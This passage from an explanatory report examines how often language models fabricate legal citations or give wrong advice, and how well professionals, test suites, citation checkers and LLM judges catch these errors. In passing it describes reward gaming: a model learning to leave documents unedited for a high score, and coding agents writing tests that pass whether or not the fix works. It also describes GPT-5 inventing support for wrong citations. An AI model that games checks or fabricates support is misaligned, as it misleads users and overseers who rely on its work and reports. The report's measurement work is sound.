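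A person looking at the page would also miss some kinds of damage to office files. *WordEval* (2026) tests for failures in Word documents that don't show up in the text or in a screenshot. It also warns that a high score on controlled tasks does not imply safe behaviour on unfamiliar documents or in long workflows.

### One legal task, eight models

The opposite experiment keeps the task fixed and changes the model. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight models on the same 92 prompts, which asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found invented citations. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some time between late 2023 and late 2025, so people without a lawyer and many lawyers were likely to use them.

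The models produced over 8,000 citations to court cases. The Princeton University researchers looked them up in CourtListener, a free archive of American court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial database. They counted a citation as fabricated if no such case existed or if the name did not match the volume and page number. One document cited a case called "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at a volume and page that belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* They counted a real case as correct even if it did not support the lawyer's point, so the share of bad citations is higher than the reported figures.

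The GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations, and the GPT-4o models of mid-2024 fabricated 1.23%. The decline did not continue with GPT-5.1, which came out more than a year later and fabricated 6.57%. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 release of GPT-4o is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001).

Obscure cases alone can't explain the rise in fabrication, even though a model has seen less text about them. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 later citations per case, and newer models cited a wider range. But the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases of all, with a median as low as 105, and had the lowest fabrication rate.

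If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing at least one fabrication at GPT-4o's best rate, and about a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57% per citation. But errors may cluster, with several fabrications in a brief on an obscure point and none in a brief on a familiar one. At GPT-5.1's rate, the share of ten-citation briefs with at least one fabrication could range from 7%, if all ten citations are fabricated in every affected brief, to 66%, if no brief contains more than one fabrication. Newer models also put more citations in each document, which raises the risk.

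These results strengthen the rival explanation that the model matters, because the fabrication rate varied twentyfold while the task stayed the same. They also show that a newer model can be better at one task and worse at another. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.1 kept 60.5% of the content and GPT-4o only 14.7%, but on legal citations GPT-5.1's fabrication rate was about five times that of the best GPT-4o release. The comparison is inexact because Laban and colleagues used the November 2024 release of GPT-4o, which is a few months newer than the one with the lowest fabrication rate. Still, a law firm that upgraded because the new model was better at editing documents might have ended up with more invented cases.

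Legal research products that retrieve each case before citing it are different systems, and a firm would need separate measurements for those.

### Almost half of all answers

The figures from journalism look far worse at first. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) project that built on an earlier BBC study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Almost half had at least one significant issue. A third had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information.

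Part of the contrast with legal citations arises because the legal figures count errors per citation, while the journalists' figures count them per answer. At GPT-5.1's error rate per citation, an answer that makes ten claims would have about an even chance of containing an error, as would a brief with ten citations, so the two sets of figures could come from equally reliable models. The journalists also counted faults that a citation check ignores, such as missing context or opinion presented as fact.

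The raters also had a stake in the result, since the assistants summarise broadcasters' reporting and may draw away their audience. The journalists knew the stories and had good reason to look hard, so they probably found more problems than an ordinary reader would, and some may have been harsh.

The EBU published these results in October 2025, and they describe the assistants of that time. They also concern answering readers' questions, which is a different task from drafting a newspaper story. No editor sees the assistant's answer before the reader does, so any error the reader misses goes uncorrected.

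### Tasks that are easy to check are easy to train on

Models do especially well on Python in DELEGATE-52, and programmers also have unusually good automatic checks. The two are probably connected, since the tests that catch errors in code can also grade a model's attempts during trial-and-error training (reinforcement learning). A program that recognises a good visit note is much harder to write. Laban and colleagues cite earlier findings that models do best in fields where developers can define such automatic rewards.

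Checks can also lower the error rate while the model is working. A coding agent that runs the tests itself will correct some of its mistakes before handing over its work. This may explain part of the improvement in *Mind the Gap*.

Low error rates and good checks therefore tend to occur together, which makes it hard to say which of them keeps harm down. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a model gets 20% of outputs wrong on a task it has not trained on and 5% on one it has, and that a check catches 80% of errors. The shares of outputs with an escaped error are then:

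| | No check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Model has not trained on the task | 20% | 4% |
| Model has trained on the task | 5% | 1% |

In this example, the figure is 1% for coding, which has both training and a test suite, and 20% for clinical notes, which have neither. The test suite accounts for a factor of five in this twentyfold difference and the training for a factor of four, so crediting the whole difference to the test suite would overstate its effect.

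An experiment could fill in all four cells. Researchers could choose half of the DELEGATE-52 domains at random and train a copy of a model on those alone. Laban and colleagues suggest that each domain could become a "mini-gym" for training, with its scoring program supplying the reward. This would work even in fields where no workplace has an automatic check. Professionals would then review drafts from every domain, some randomly assigned to have a particular check, such as a test suite or a recording, and others to work without it. Comparing reviews of the same draft with and without the check would isolate the check's effect, because the model's training would be the same in both cases. Comparing the trained domains with the others would show the effect of training.

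The cell with both training and a check might well be worse than 1%. If the scoring program used in training tests for the same things as the workplace check, the model will have learned to pass that check, and its remaining errors will mostly be ones the check cannot detect. Laban and colleagues warn that a carelessly designed reward could teach a model to leave the document unedited or to keep a copy of the original in it. Either would earn a high score but be useless to the person who asked for the edit.

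Without such an experiment, the most informative tasks are those that have either a low error rate or good checks, but not both. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether a cited case exists, and a program could do much of that work. Fabrication still rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, so a task can be easy to check without having a low error rate. An untested Python script that draws one chart for a board meeting is the opposite case, because models handle Python well but nobody checks the script. Coding's safety comes mainly from the model if such scripts do no more harm than tested code with the same stakes, and from the tests if they do much more.

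## Experiments on whether professionals catch a model's errors

In much professional work, the only check on a model's draft is a person who reads it. A doctor signs the note, a law partner signs the brief, an editor approves the story, and a software project's maintainers decide whether to accept the code. How much protection these reviewers provide depends on the share of errors they catch. Researchers can measure this by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many the reviewers correct.

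These experiments usually test for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over the evidence. It can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong suggestion or to overlook something the machine did not mention. The results of most experiments don't distinguish it from the deliberate skimming in Huang and colleagues' theory, because both leave the same error in the text.

### Four bad drafts out of eighteen

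Biro and colleagues published the most direct test of message drafts in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. The PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each handled 18 simulated patient messages. Every message came with an AI-generated reply that the physician could edit before "sending", and four of the replies contained planted errors.

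Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists four flawed AI drafts. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction, and only one physician corrected all four adequately. The average physician caught about a third of the errors, close to the 30% in the invented example of a clinician who skims.

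Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others must have edited it and still left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as a sign of careful review would therefore overestimate how many errors its doctors catch. The physicians' opinions of the drafts were also a poor guide to whether they had caught the errors. Of the 20 physicians, 15 called the drafts safe to use, though at least 14 of those 15 had just left an error in a draft.

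If 7 of 20 physicians catch an error, the catch rate among similar physicians could plausibly be between about 18% and 57%, because the sample is so small. The experiment also included only four errors, and a different four might have been easier to spot. No group wrote replies from scratch, so it is unknown how many of these physicians would have missed the blood clot without a misleading draft. But even a 57% catch rate is far too low for a hospital that relies on physicians to stop nearly every dangerous error.

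### Wrong suggestions about medical images

In the best-known earlier measurement, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the findings are. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI system's, but the researchers had simulated the AI and made some of its ratings wrong on purpose.

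*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Moderately experienced radiologists did little better than the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, at 24.8%. The figures for wrong suggestions can serve as catch rates, because a radiologist who gives the right rating despite a wrong suggestion has in effect caught an error.

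These results do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare the results with how the radiologists performed without AI. The fall from 80% to 20% therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. A simulated AI can also be wrong about an easy image, whereas a real one probably errs more on images that radiologists also find hard. If so, radiologists could catch an even smaller share of a real AI's errors.

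AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that an image showed no cancer. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. So they missed at least some cancers because they hardly looked at them, rather than because they studied them and then deferred to the AI.

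A false alarm may be easier to deal with, because it directs the reviewer to a particular spot. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked harmless blood vessel features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both times, so the false alarms had no visible effect on them. There were only 30 readings per group, but unlike the mammogram experiment, this one included readings without AI.

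### Errors in a language model's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases.

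Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

These averages understate the effect because they include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was twice the average. Physicians would then have correctly diagnosed about 54% to 62% of the cases with flawed advice, depending on whether the adjusted or the raw difference is used. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the rate among those who saw the errors was probably lower.

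A model's own errors are more realistic than planted ones. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) left GPT-4's mistakes unaltered. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice: a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan.

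The table compares their results with those of the other experiments. The ranges for the radiologists using GPT-4 depend on whether the model's explanation was also wrong.

| Reviewers | What they reviewed | Wrong outputs they corrected or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians | Draft replies to patients | About 33% corrected |
| Radiologists | Simulated ratings of mammograms | 20% (inexperienced) to 46% (very experienced) corrected |
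| AI-trained physicians | GPT-4o's diagnoses with planted errors | Roughly 54–62% corrected (estimate) |
| Radiologists | GPT-4's single diagnosis | 69–75% rejected |
| Radiologists | GPT-4's list of five diagnoses | 20–37% rejected |
| Radiologists | GPT-4's diagnosis with reasoning | 70% rejected |

Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is easier than correcting it, since the radiologist may replace it with another wrong one. The measure can also be too harsh, because a radiologist who would have made the same mistake alone counts as having followed the AI.

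The low figure for lists is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. This may be partly because the three kinds of advice were wrong about different cases. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases, the single diagnosis in five and the diagnosis given with reasoning in four, so the list may have included some particularly convincing mistakes.

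Overall, radiologists who saw the model's reasoning did best, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them find the model's errors. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage over the other formats disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all were wrong. It remained in a different analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, so it is still unclear whether seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find errors.

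### Lawyers and journalists

There seems to be no published trial in which lawyers or news editors reviewed drafts with planted errors. The closest legal evidence is a randomised trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. At the end, every student used AI to revise a legal memo they had written without it. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, adds that the students had 20 minutes to revise and used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

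If a strong memo got worse, its writer had accepted changes they should have rejected. But some of the decline may be an artefact of the marking. A memo that scored very well the first time may have had a generous marker, and would then tend to score lower the second time even if its quality had not changed.

*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-week study of a student newsroom. Five students used a tool built on GPT-4 to turn news articles into scripts for short videos, and an editor reviewed every video before publication. The students rewrote about half of the typical script, but the AI still introduced 11 of the 15 major errors, and the students accepted all 11. Wang and colleagues call the editor's criticism essential. Nobody planted the errors, so the number the editor also missed is unknown.

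Professionals may lack skill at the particular task they are reviewing. Two professional television journalists who tried the tool also accepted poor suggestions, such as meaningless phrases and an overly cheerful tone. Wang and colleagues think the journalists treated the AI as the expert because they knew news but were new to this kind of video.

### What raises the catch rate

Human review can catch most of a machine's errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of 88%. The message-checking clinician in the earlier example would need to catch about the same share of errors to match the tested code. Speech recognition errors may be unusually easy to catch, because a misheard word often makes nonsense of its sentence, while a language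 model's errors usually read smoothly.

Showing reviewers the source beside a model's claim can help them check it. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment in which two legally trained employees checked one-sentence AI summaries of legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Highlighting the words in the complaint that had most influenced the model cut the time per summary from 148 seconds to 83. Highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time. In Nielsen and colleagues' own experiment with 206 law students, highlights shortened work on complaints by 30% without lowering its measured quality.

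Both results concern speed, and neither shows that reviewers caught more errors. The two employees also said that the highlights increased their trust in the summaries, which would be a drawback if a summary were wrong. Reviewers can miss errors even with the source on the screen. The physicians in the message experiment had each patient's own words and still missed the signs of a blood clot.

They might have done better by reading the message and deciding what to say before they looked at the draft. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, recommends this order, in which the clinician forms a hypothesis first and then treats the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence. This is plausible, but Sánchez presents it as a framework, not a finding. The results of *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* fit it loosely. Wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography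 students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who trusted the AI less and may have held on to their first decision. Forming a view first does not always prevent harm, since the law students in Minnesota had written whole memos of their own and some still made those memos worse when they used the AI.

Experience helped in most of the imaging experiments, but to varying degrees. Experienced readers were not misled by false aneurysms, but they caught less than half of the wrong mammogram ratings. Whether training in AI helps is less clear. Physicians in the Pakistan trial were still misled by the model's errors after a 20-hour course, but every participant took the course, so untrained physicians may have done much worse. In an interview with RSNA, the radiologists' society, Dratsch suggested teaching users how a system reasons, showing them the probability of each output and making them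 feel accountable for their decisions. None of the experiments above tested those measures separately.

More time should help people who want to check, but it may not be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. The Minnesota researchers advise lawyers not to use AI under tight deadlines or when mentally tired. This advice is sensible, although they did not compare shorter and longer deadlines. Careful review can also use up much of the time the AI saves. In a simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each drafted note.

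Another approach is to warn reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. A general warning does not show reviewers which outputs are wrong. Telling reviewers that some of the drafts they are checking contain planted errors might have a stronger effect, but the experiments above did not compare reviewers who knew this with those who did not.

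Encountering errors firsthand may do more to persuade people to check. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. But the cause could run the other way, because students who check more citations will find more fabricated ones. Knowing the penalty was not the main difference between careful and careless students, since 81.6% of the sample knew that citing invented cases could put them in contempt of court.

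Reviewers who were more suspicious of a model would catch more of its errors, but they could also reject more of its good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

### Vigilance in the laboratory and at work

These experiments may make professionals look more careless than they are. The patients were invented, so no one could come to harm and the physicians had no memory of them to draw on. Participants in the message experiment also had to work through every draft. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that physicians in real clinics use only a minority of drafts. The drafts they discard may include many of the bad ones.

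There are equally good reasons to think that professionals are less vigilant at work than in these experiments. People tend to be more careful when they know that researchers are watching, and an experiment lasts an hour or two rather than a whole working week. Errors were also common in these tests, affecting 22% of the message drafts and half of the cases for the physicians in Pakistan who received flawed advice. Hu and colleagues cite a study of cancer patients' messages in which about 7% of AI drafts risked severe harm or death. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many correct drafts reduced their participants' attention, and a longer run of correct drafts would presumably reduce it further. Huang and colleagues' theory predicts the same even for a purely rational worker.

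Nobody knows which of these effects is larger. *From authoring to editing* (2026), a paper about notes drafted by AI scribes, points out that human review protects patients only if the review takes place and the reviewer is good at it, and that published evidence establishes neither. A clinic could test this by slipping a few faulty drafts into its ordinary queue and having a second person stop any that a doctor approves. Until someone does this, comparisons within an experiment, such as between experienced and inexperienced readers, are more trustworthy than its absolute catch rate.

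### Errors a reviewer can find

The most useful way to sort tasks is by whether the errors are in the text or consist of something missing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafting. A reviewer can check a misquoted judgment against the original, but can discover that the model missed a controlling precedent only by doing the research again.

Two of the four errors in the message experiment were of this kind, because the drafts about the blood clot and the sick child left out the warning that mattered. The physicians missed these omissions about as often as they missed the misspelt medicine and the outdated vaccine advice. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but they suggest that readers who aren't comparing the draft with anything can miss even a visible error.

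Redoing the work to check a model's output takes little time in some tasks. A physician can read a patient's message in a minute and decide whether it sounds urgent, so a physician who reads the message before the model's reply can find an omission fairly easily. Finding a missing precedent may take a lawyer all afternoon. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Reviewers are therefore likely to look least closely at the work that takes the most effort to check independently.

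Reviewing a model's draft is feasible when the reviewer has the knowledge and material to find the right answer independently, and doing so takes much less work than producing the draft. Errors should also be frequent enough, or their consequences for the reviewer serious enough, to keep the reviewer looking for them. A doctor who has just taken a patient's history is well placed to notice an invented aspirin allergy in the note. A colleague who signs the same note the next day, with no recording and no memory of the visit, can correct the spelling but cannot tell that the allergy is false.

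## Experiments on automatic checks: tests, citation checkers and second models

A program can check every draft without tiring, but the errors it can find depend on what it compares the draft with. A test suite runs the code, and a citation checker looks up the sources a document cites. A second language model may have only the text and what it learned in training.

### Code that passes its tests

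In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported how often AI-written code that passes automated tests is good enough to use. The code came from attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent tries to solve each problem by proposing a change to the program's code, called a pull request, and a grading program runs tests on the result.

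METR recruited four maintainers from three of these projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have merged only about half of the 265 that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions.

METR adjusted the scores because maintainers also reject good work. It gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. The adjusted scores are rough because, with so few human changes, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from 54% to 80%.

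Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for instance too long or at odds with the project's conventions. Badly written code that works does no immediate harm, so "half" overstates how much dangerous code gets past the tests. But style probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which was about as large when METR counted every change that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard.

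The result also covers only code that passed the tests. Because it leaves out the faulty changes that the tests stopped, it doesn't show what share of faulty changes the tests catch.

The newest agent in the study dates from late 2025, and current agents would probably do better. Each agent had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise after reading the maintainer's comments. For this reason, METR does not present the result as a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic tools.

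Tests can also reject good code. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one whose tests had rejected a valid fix. It is more common in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so correct code fails, while others cover too little of the requested feature, so unfinished code passes.

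Professional programmers wrote those tests. When an agent writes its own tests, passing them may not show that its code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' attempts to speed up slow programs. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they would have passed whether or not the fix worked. Of 30 merged fixes that the researchers timed, 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. A reviewer can catch such tests by first running each new test on the old code, where it should fail.

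### Stronger models and the same tests

A test suite's catch rate also depends on which model wrote the code. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, and used a larger collection of tests to identify the wrong solutions. HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Ranking the 17 models by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of their wrong solutions that passed.

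The tests caught 98.5% of Vicuna's wrong code but only 69% of GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o would have to write wrong code about a twentieth as often as Vicuna for as few errors to escape. The catch rate probably fell because a weak model's faulty code fails on almost any input, whereas a stronger model's remaining mistakes concern unusual cases, such as an invoice paid on the last permitted day. All of these models are old, but the explanation is not specific to them.

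Many coding agents try again until their code passes. This cannot make up for weak tests, as a formula of Iyengar's shows. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the tests pass right code with probability τ and wrong code with probability f. If the agent makes N independent attempts and submits one that passed, the chance that it submits correct code is

[τp ÷ (τp + f(1 − p))] × [1 − (1 − τp − f(1 − p))^N]

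The first bracket is the share of passing attempts that are right, which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as the agent makes more attempts. For example, an agent might get a hard task right on 10% of attempts, with tests that always pass correct code. If the tests also pass 1.5% of wrong code, the agent can end up with correct code at most 88% of the time. If they pass 31% of wrong code, the maximum falls to 26%, and in the remaining cases the programmer eventually receives wrong code that passed every test.

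Some automatic checks give a score instead of a pass or fail, and their users can raise the pass mark for a stronger model. Iyengar looked at 19 scoring models that graded maths answers from a larger and a smaller version of Llama. With one pass mark for both versions, 16 scoring models let through more of the larger version's wrong answers than of the smaller one's. After Iyengar reset the marks so that 90% of each version's correct answers passed, only 9 did, which is what chance would produce. An ordinary test suite has no pass mark to adjust, so a company that switches to a stronger model needs to measure again how well its tests catch errors, and probably add more tests.

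### Whether the source exists

A citation checker's simplest job is to look up the source. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific references, counts a reference as real if a matching record exists and the title, authors, venue and year agree with it. A correctly cited paper meets this standard even if it contradicts the writer's claim.

Even whether a cited source exists can be hard to settle. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked 40,840 model-written citations against five databases and classed 21.7% as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. The only error a gap in a database can cause is to make a real source look doubtful.

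Liu and colleagues, who measured how often ChatGPT models invent court cases, also tested whether AI can find bad citations. Their benchmark has 1,300 excerpts. Of these, 1,000 come from American appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 are AI-generated statements of what a court decided, most of them wrong. The table shows the five kinds of error and each tested model's recall, the share of errors it found, on the 390 excerpts set aside for testing. Both tested models could search a free legal database and the web.

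| Error | What a checker has to do | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the citation | 100% | 100% |
| The name belongs to a different case | Look it up and compare names | 100% | 100% |
| The quotation has altered words | Search the judgment's text | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| The judgment does not support the claim | Read and understand the judgment | 83.2% | 60.3% |
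| The page reference is wrong | Find that page and read it | 52.8% | 18.9% |

Recall is the same thing as a catch rate, and GPT-5's overall figure was 84.4%. It achieved this by flagging a great deal. Its precision, the share of flags that pointed to a real error, was 40.8%, so about six flags in ten were false alarms. Researchers often combine the two measures into one score, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

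GPT-5's F1 score is 55.0%. Claude Code, running the newer Opus 4.8, scored 68.8%, with a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%. The checker with the higher F1 is not better for every user. A lawyer about to sign a brief might accept many false alarms to find more errors, but a court clerk who screens hundreds of filings might not. False alarms would also make up a larger share of the flags in ordinary work, where errors are less common than in the benchmark, because more than half of the benchmark's excerpts contained an error.

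Citations are hard to check partly because free databases are incomplete. They often lack the official page numbers, which makes page references hard for any model to check, and they lack some cases altogether. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that could not be found in the free database. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as errors, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5. Lawyers who pay for a commercial database can settle most such doubts quickly, but people representing themselves usually can't. Canada has a free and nearly complete collection of recent judgments, and Liu and colleagues cite a Canadian ruling that treats checking a case as one simple search.

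Checking citations also takes many steps. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although half of the excerpts had no more than two citations. It reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations. The checker did, however, find more than ten slips that the human authors had missed, such as "Plyer" for "Plyler".

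### Whether the source supports the claim

A checker can approve a bad citation even when it is given the cited source. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from court opinions and briefs and either swapped in a different case or changed only the page number. Fourteen model set-ups then read each passage with the source it now cited. They caught 93–100% of the swaps to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

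One opinion cites a ruling about Donald Trump's casinos for the point that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and attributed a sentence about context to page 371, though no such sentence appears there. GPT-5 invented support like this for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed. A lawyer who read only the model's explanation would have been more confident in the citation after the check.

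Many of these citations included a direct quotation. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 missed the error, the quoted words were not on the page, so an ordinary text search would have caught most of these errors.

Stricter instructions to check the page itself raised the catch rate in opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. They also made the models wrongly flag more good citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false alarm rate, for example, rose from 11.9% to 36.4%. Even without the stricter instructions, false alarms can outnumber the errors found. GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning, caught 82.0% of wrong pages in briefs and wrongly flagged 14.4% of good citations. In a brief with 40 page citations, two of them wrong, it would on average find 1.6 errors and raise 5.5 false alarms. The models' true accuracy may be slightly higher, since some of the altered pages probably support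 the claim by chance.

A text search can report a legitimate quotation as fabricated. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions and answers on Canadian law, includes quotations that join the opening of a provision to one of its later subparagraphs. A search for the whole string would not find these, so the researchers had the program look for each fragment separately.

A quotation that passes an automatic check can still fail to prove the claim it is meant to support. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Among claims with at least one genuine quotation, the share supported under a strict standard was 36% for the weakest of three OpenAI models and 79% for the best. Under a lenient standard, the share ranged from 87% to nearly 100%, so quotations that fell short of the strict standard were usually relevant but did not establish everything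 the model had claimed. Another language model made these judgements, which adds some uncertainty.

Checking only that a cited paper exists can miss most faulty citations in biomedical research. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had AI agents with search tools answer unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real paper. A judge model rated 15.9% of the rest as not supporting the claim, and a judge from another model family rated 10.6% that way. At those rates, a lookup would catch 7 faulty citations in every 1,000 and miss between 105 and 158 others. One answer gave a roughly correct figure for a vaccine's effectiveness but linked it to an eye study that never mentions vaccines. Jeong suspects that such links are more dangerous than invented ones because a working link reassures the reader, but has not tested this.

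### A second model as the judge

Whether a source supports a claim depends on what both of them mean, so developers usually automate that part of the check by asking another language model, called a judge. Companies that sell AI scribes, for example, can have a judge compare each note with the transcript.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight designs of LLM judge on 500 pairs of clinical notes. The notes in each pair were identical except for one error. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges scored the faulty note below the correct one 79–94% of the time. When it was an omission, they did so 50–63% of the time, and chance would give 50%. In a clinic, the judge sees only one note. Without a pair to compare, the strongest design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference too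 small to be useful.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Its catch rate was 58.9% for omissions that the researchers graded as critical. In their study of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues warn that the pass marks from this benchmark did not carry over to real products' notes, so each clinic would have to set its own. The lead author works for Composo, which uses this kind of judge in its own evaluations, and that makes the poor results for ordinary judges more credible.

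*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports much better results when doctors list the facts to check. Clinicians wrote down the key facts that a hospital discharge summary should contain, and several models voted on whether each fact was there. The models' agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 81% on a scale that corrects for chance, compared with 67% for a single physician. But the clinicians had already decided which facts mattered, which is a large part of the review.

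Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Many of the items were ones on which people also disagree, so some of these errors are debatable. Human annotators' errors were less correlated on the same measure, however.

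Iyengar found the same weakness in maths, where a third of 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on a set of hard science questions, using nine verdicts cut that share by a quarter, because fewer of the wrong answers fooled most of the judges.

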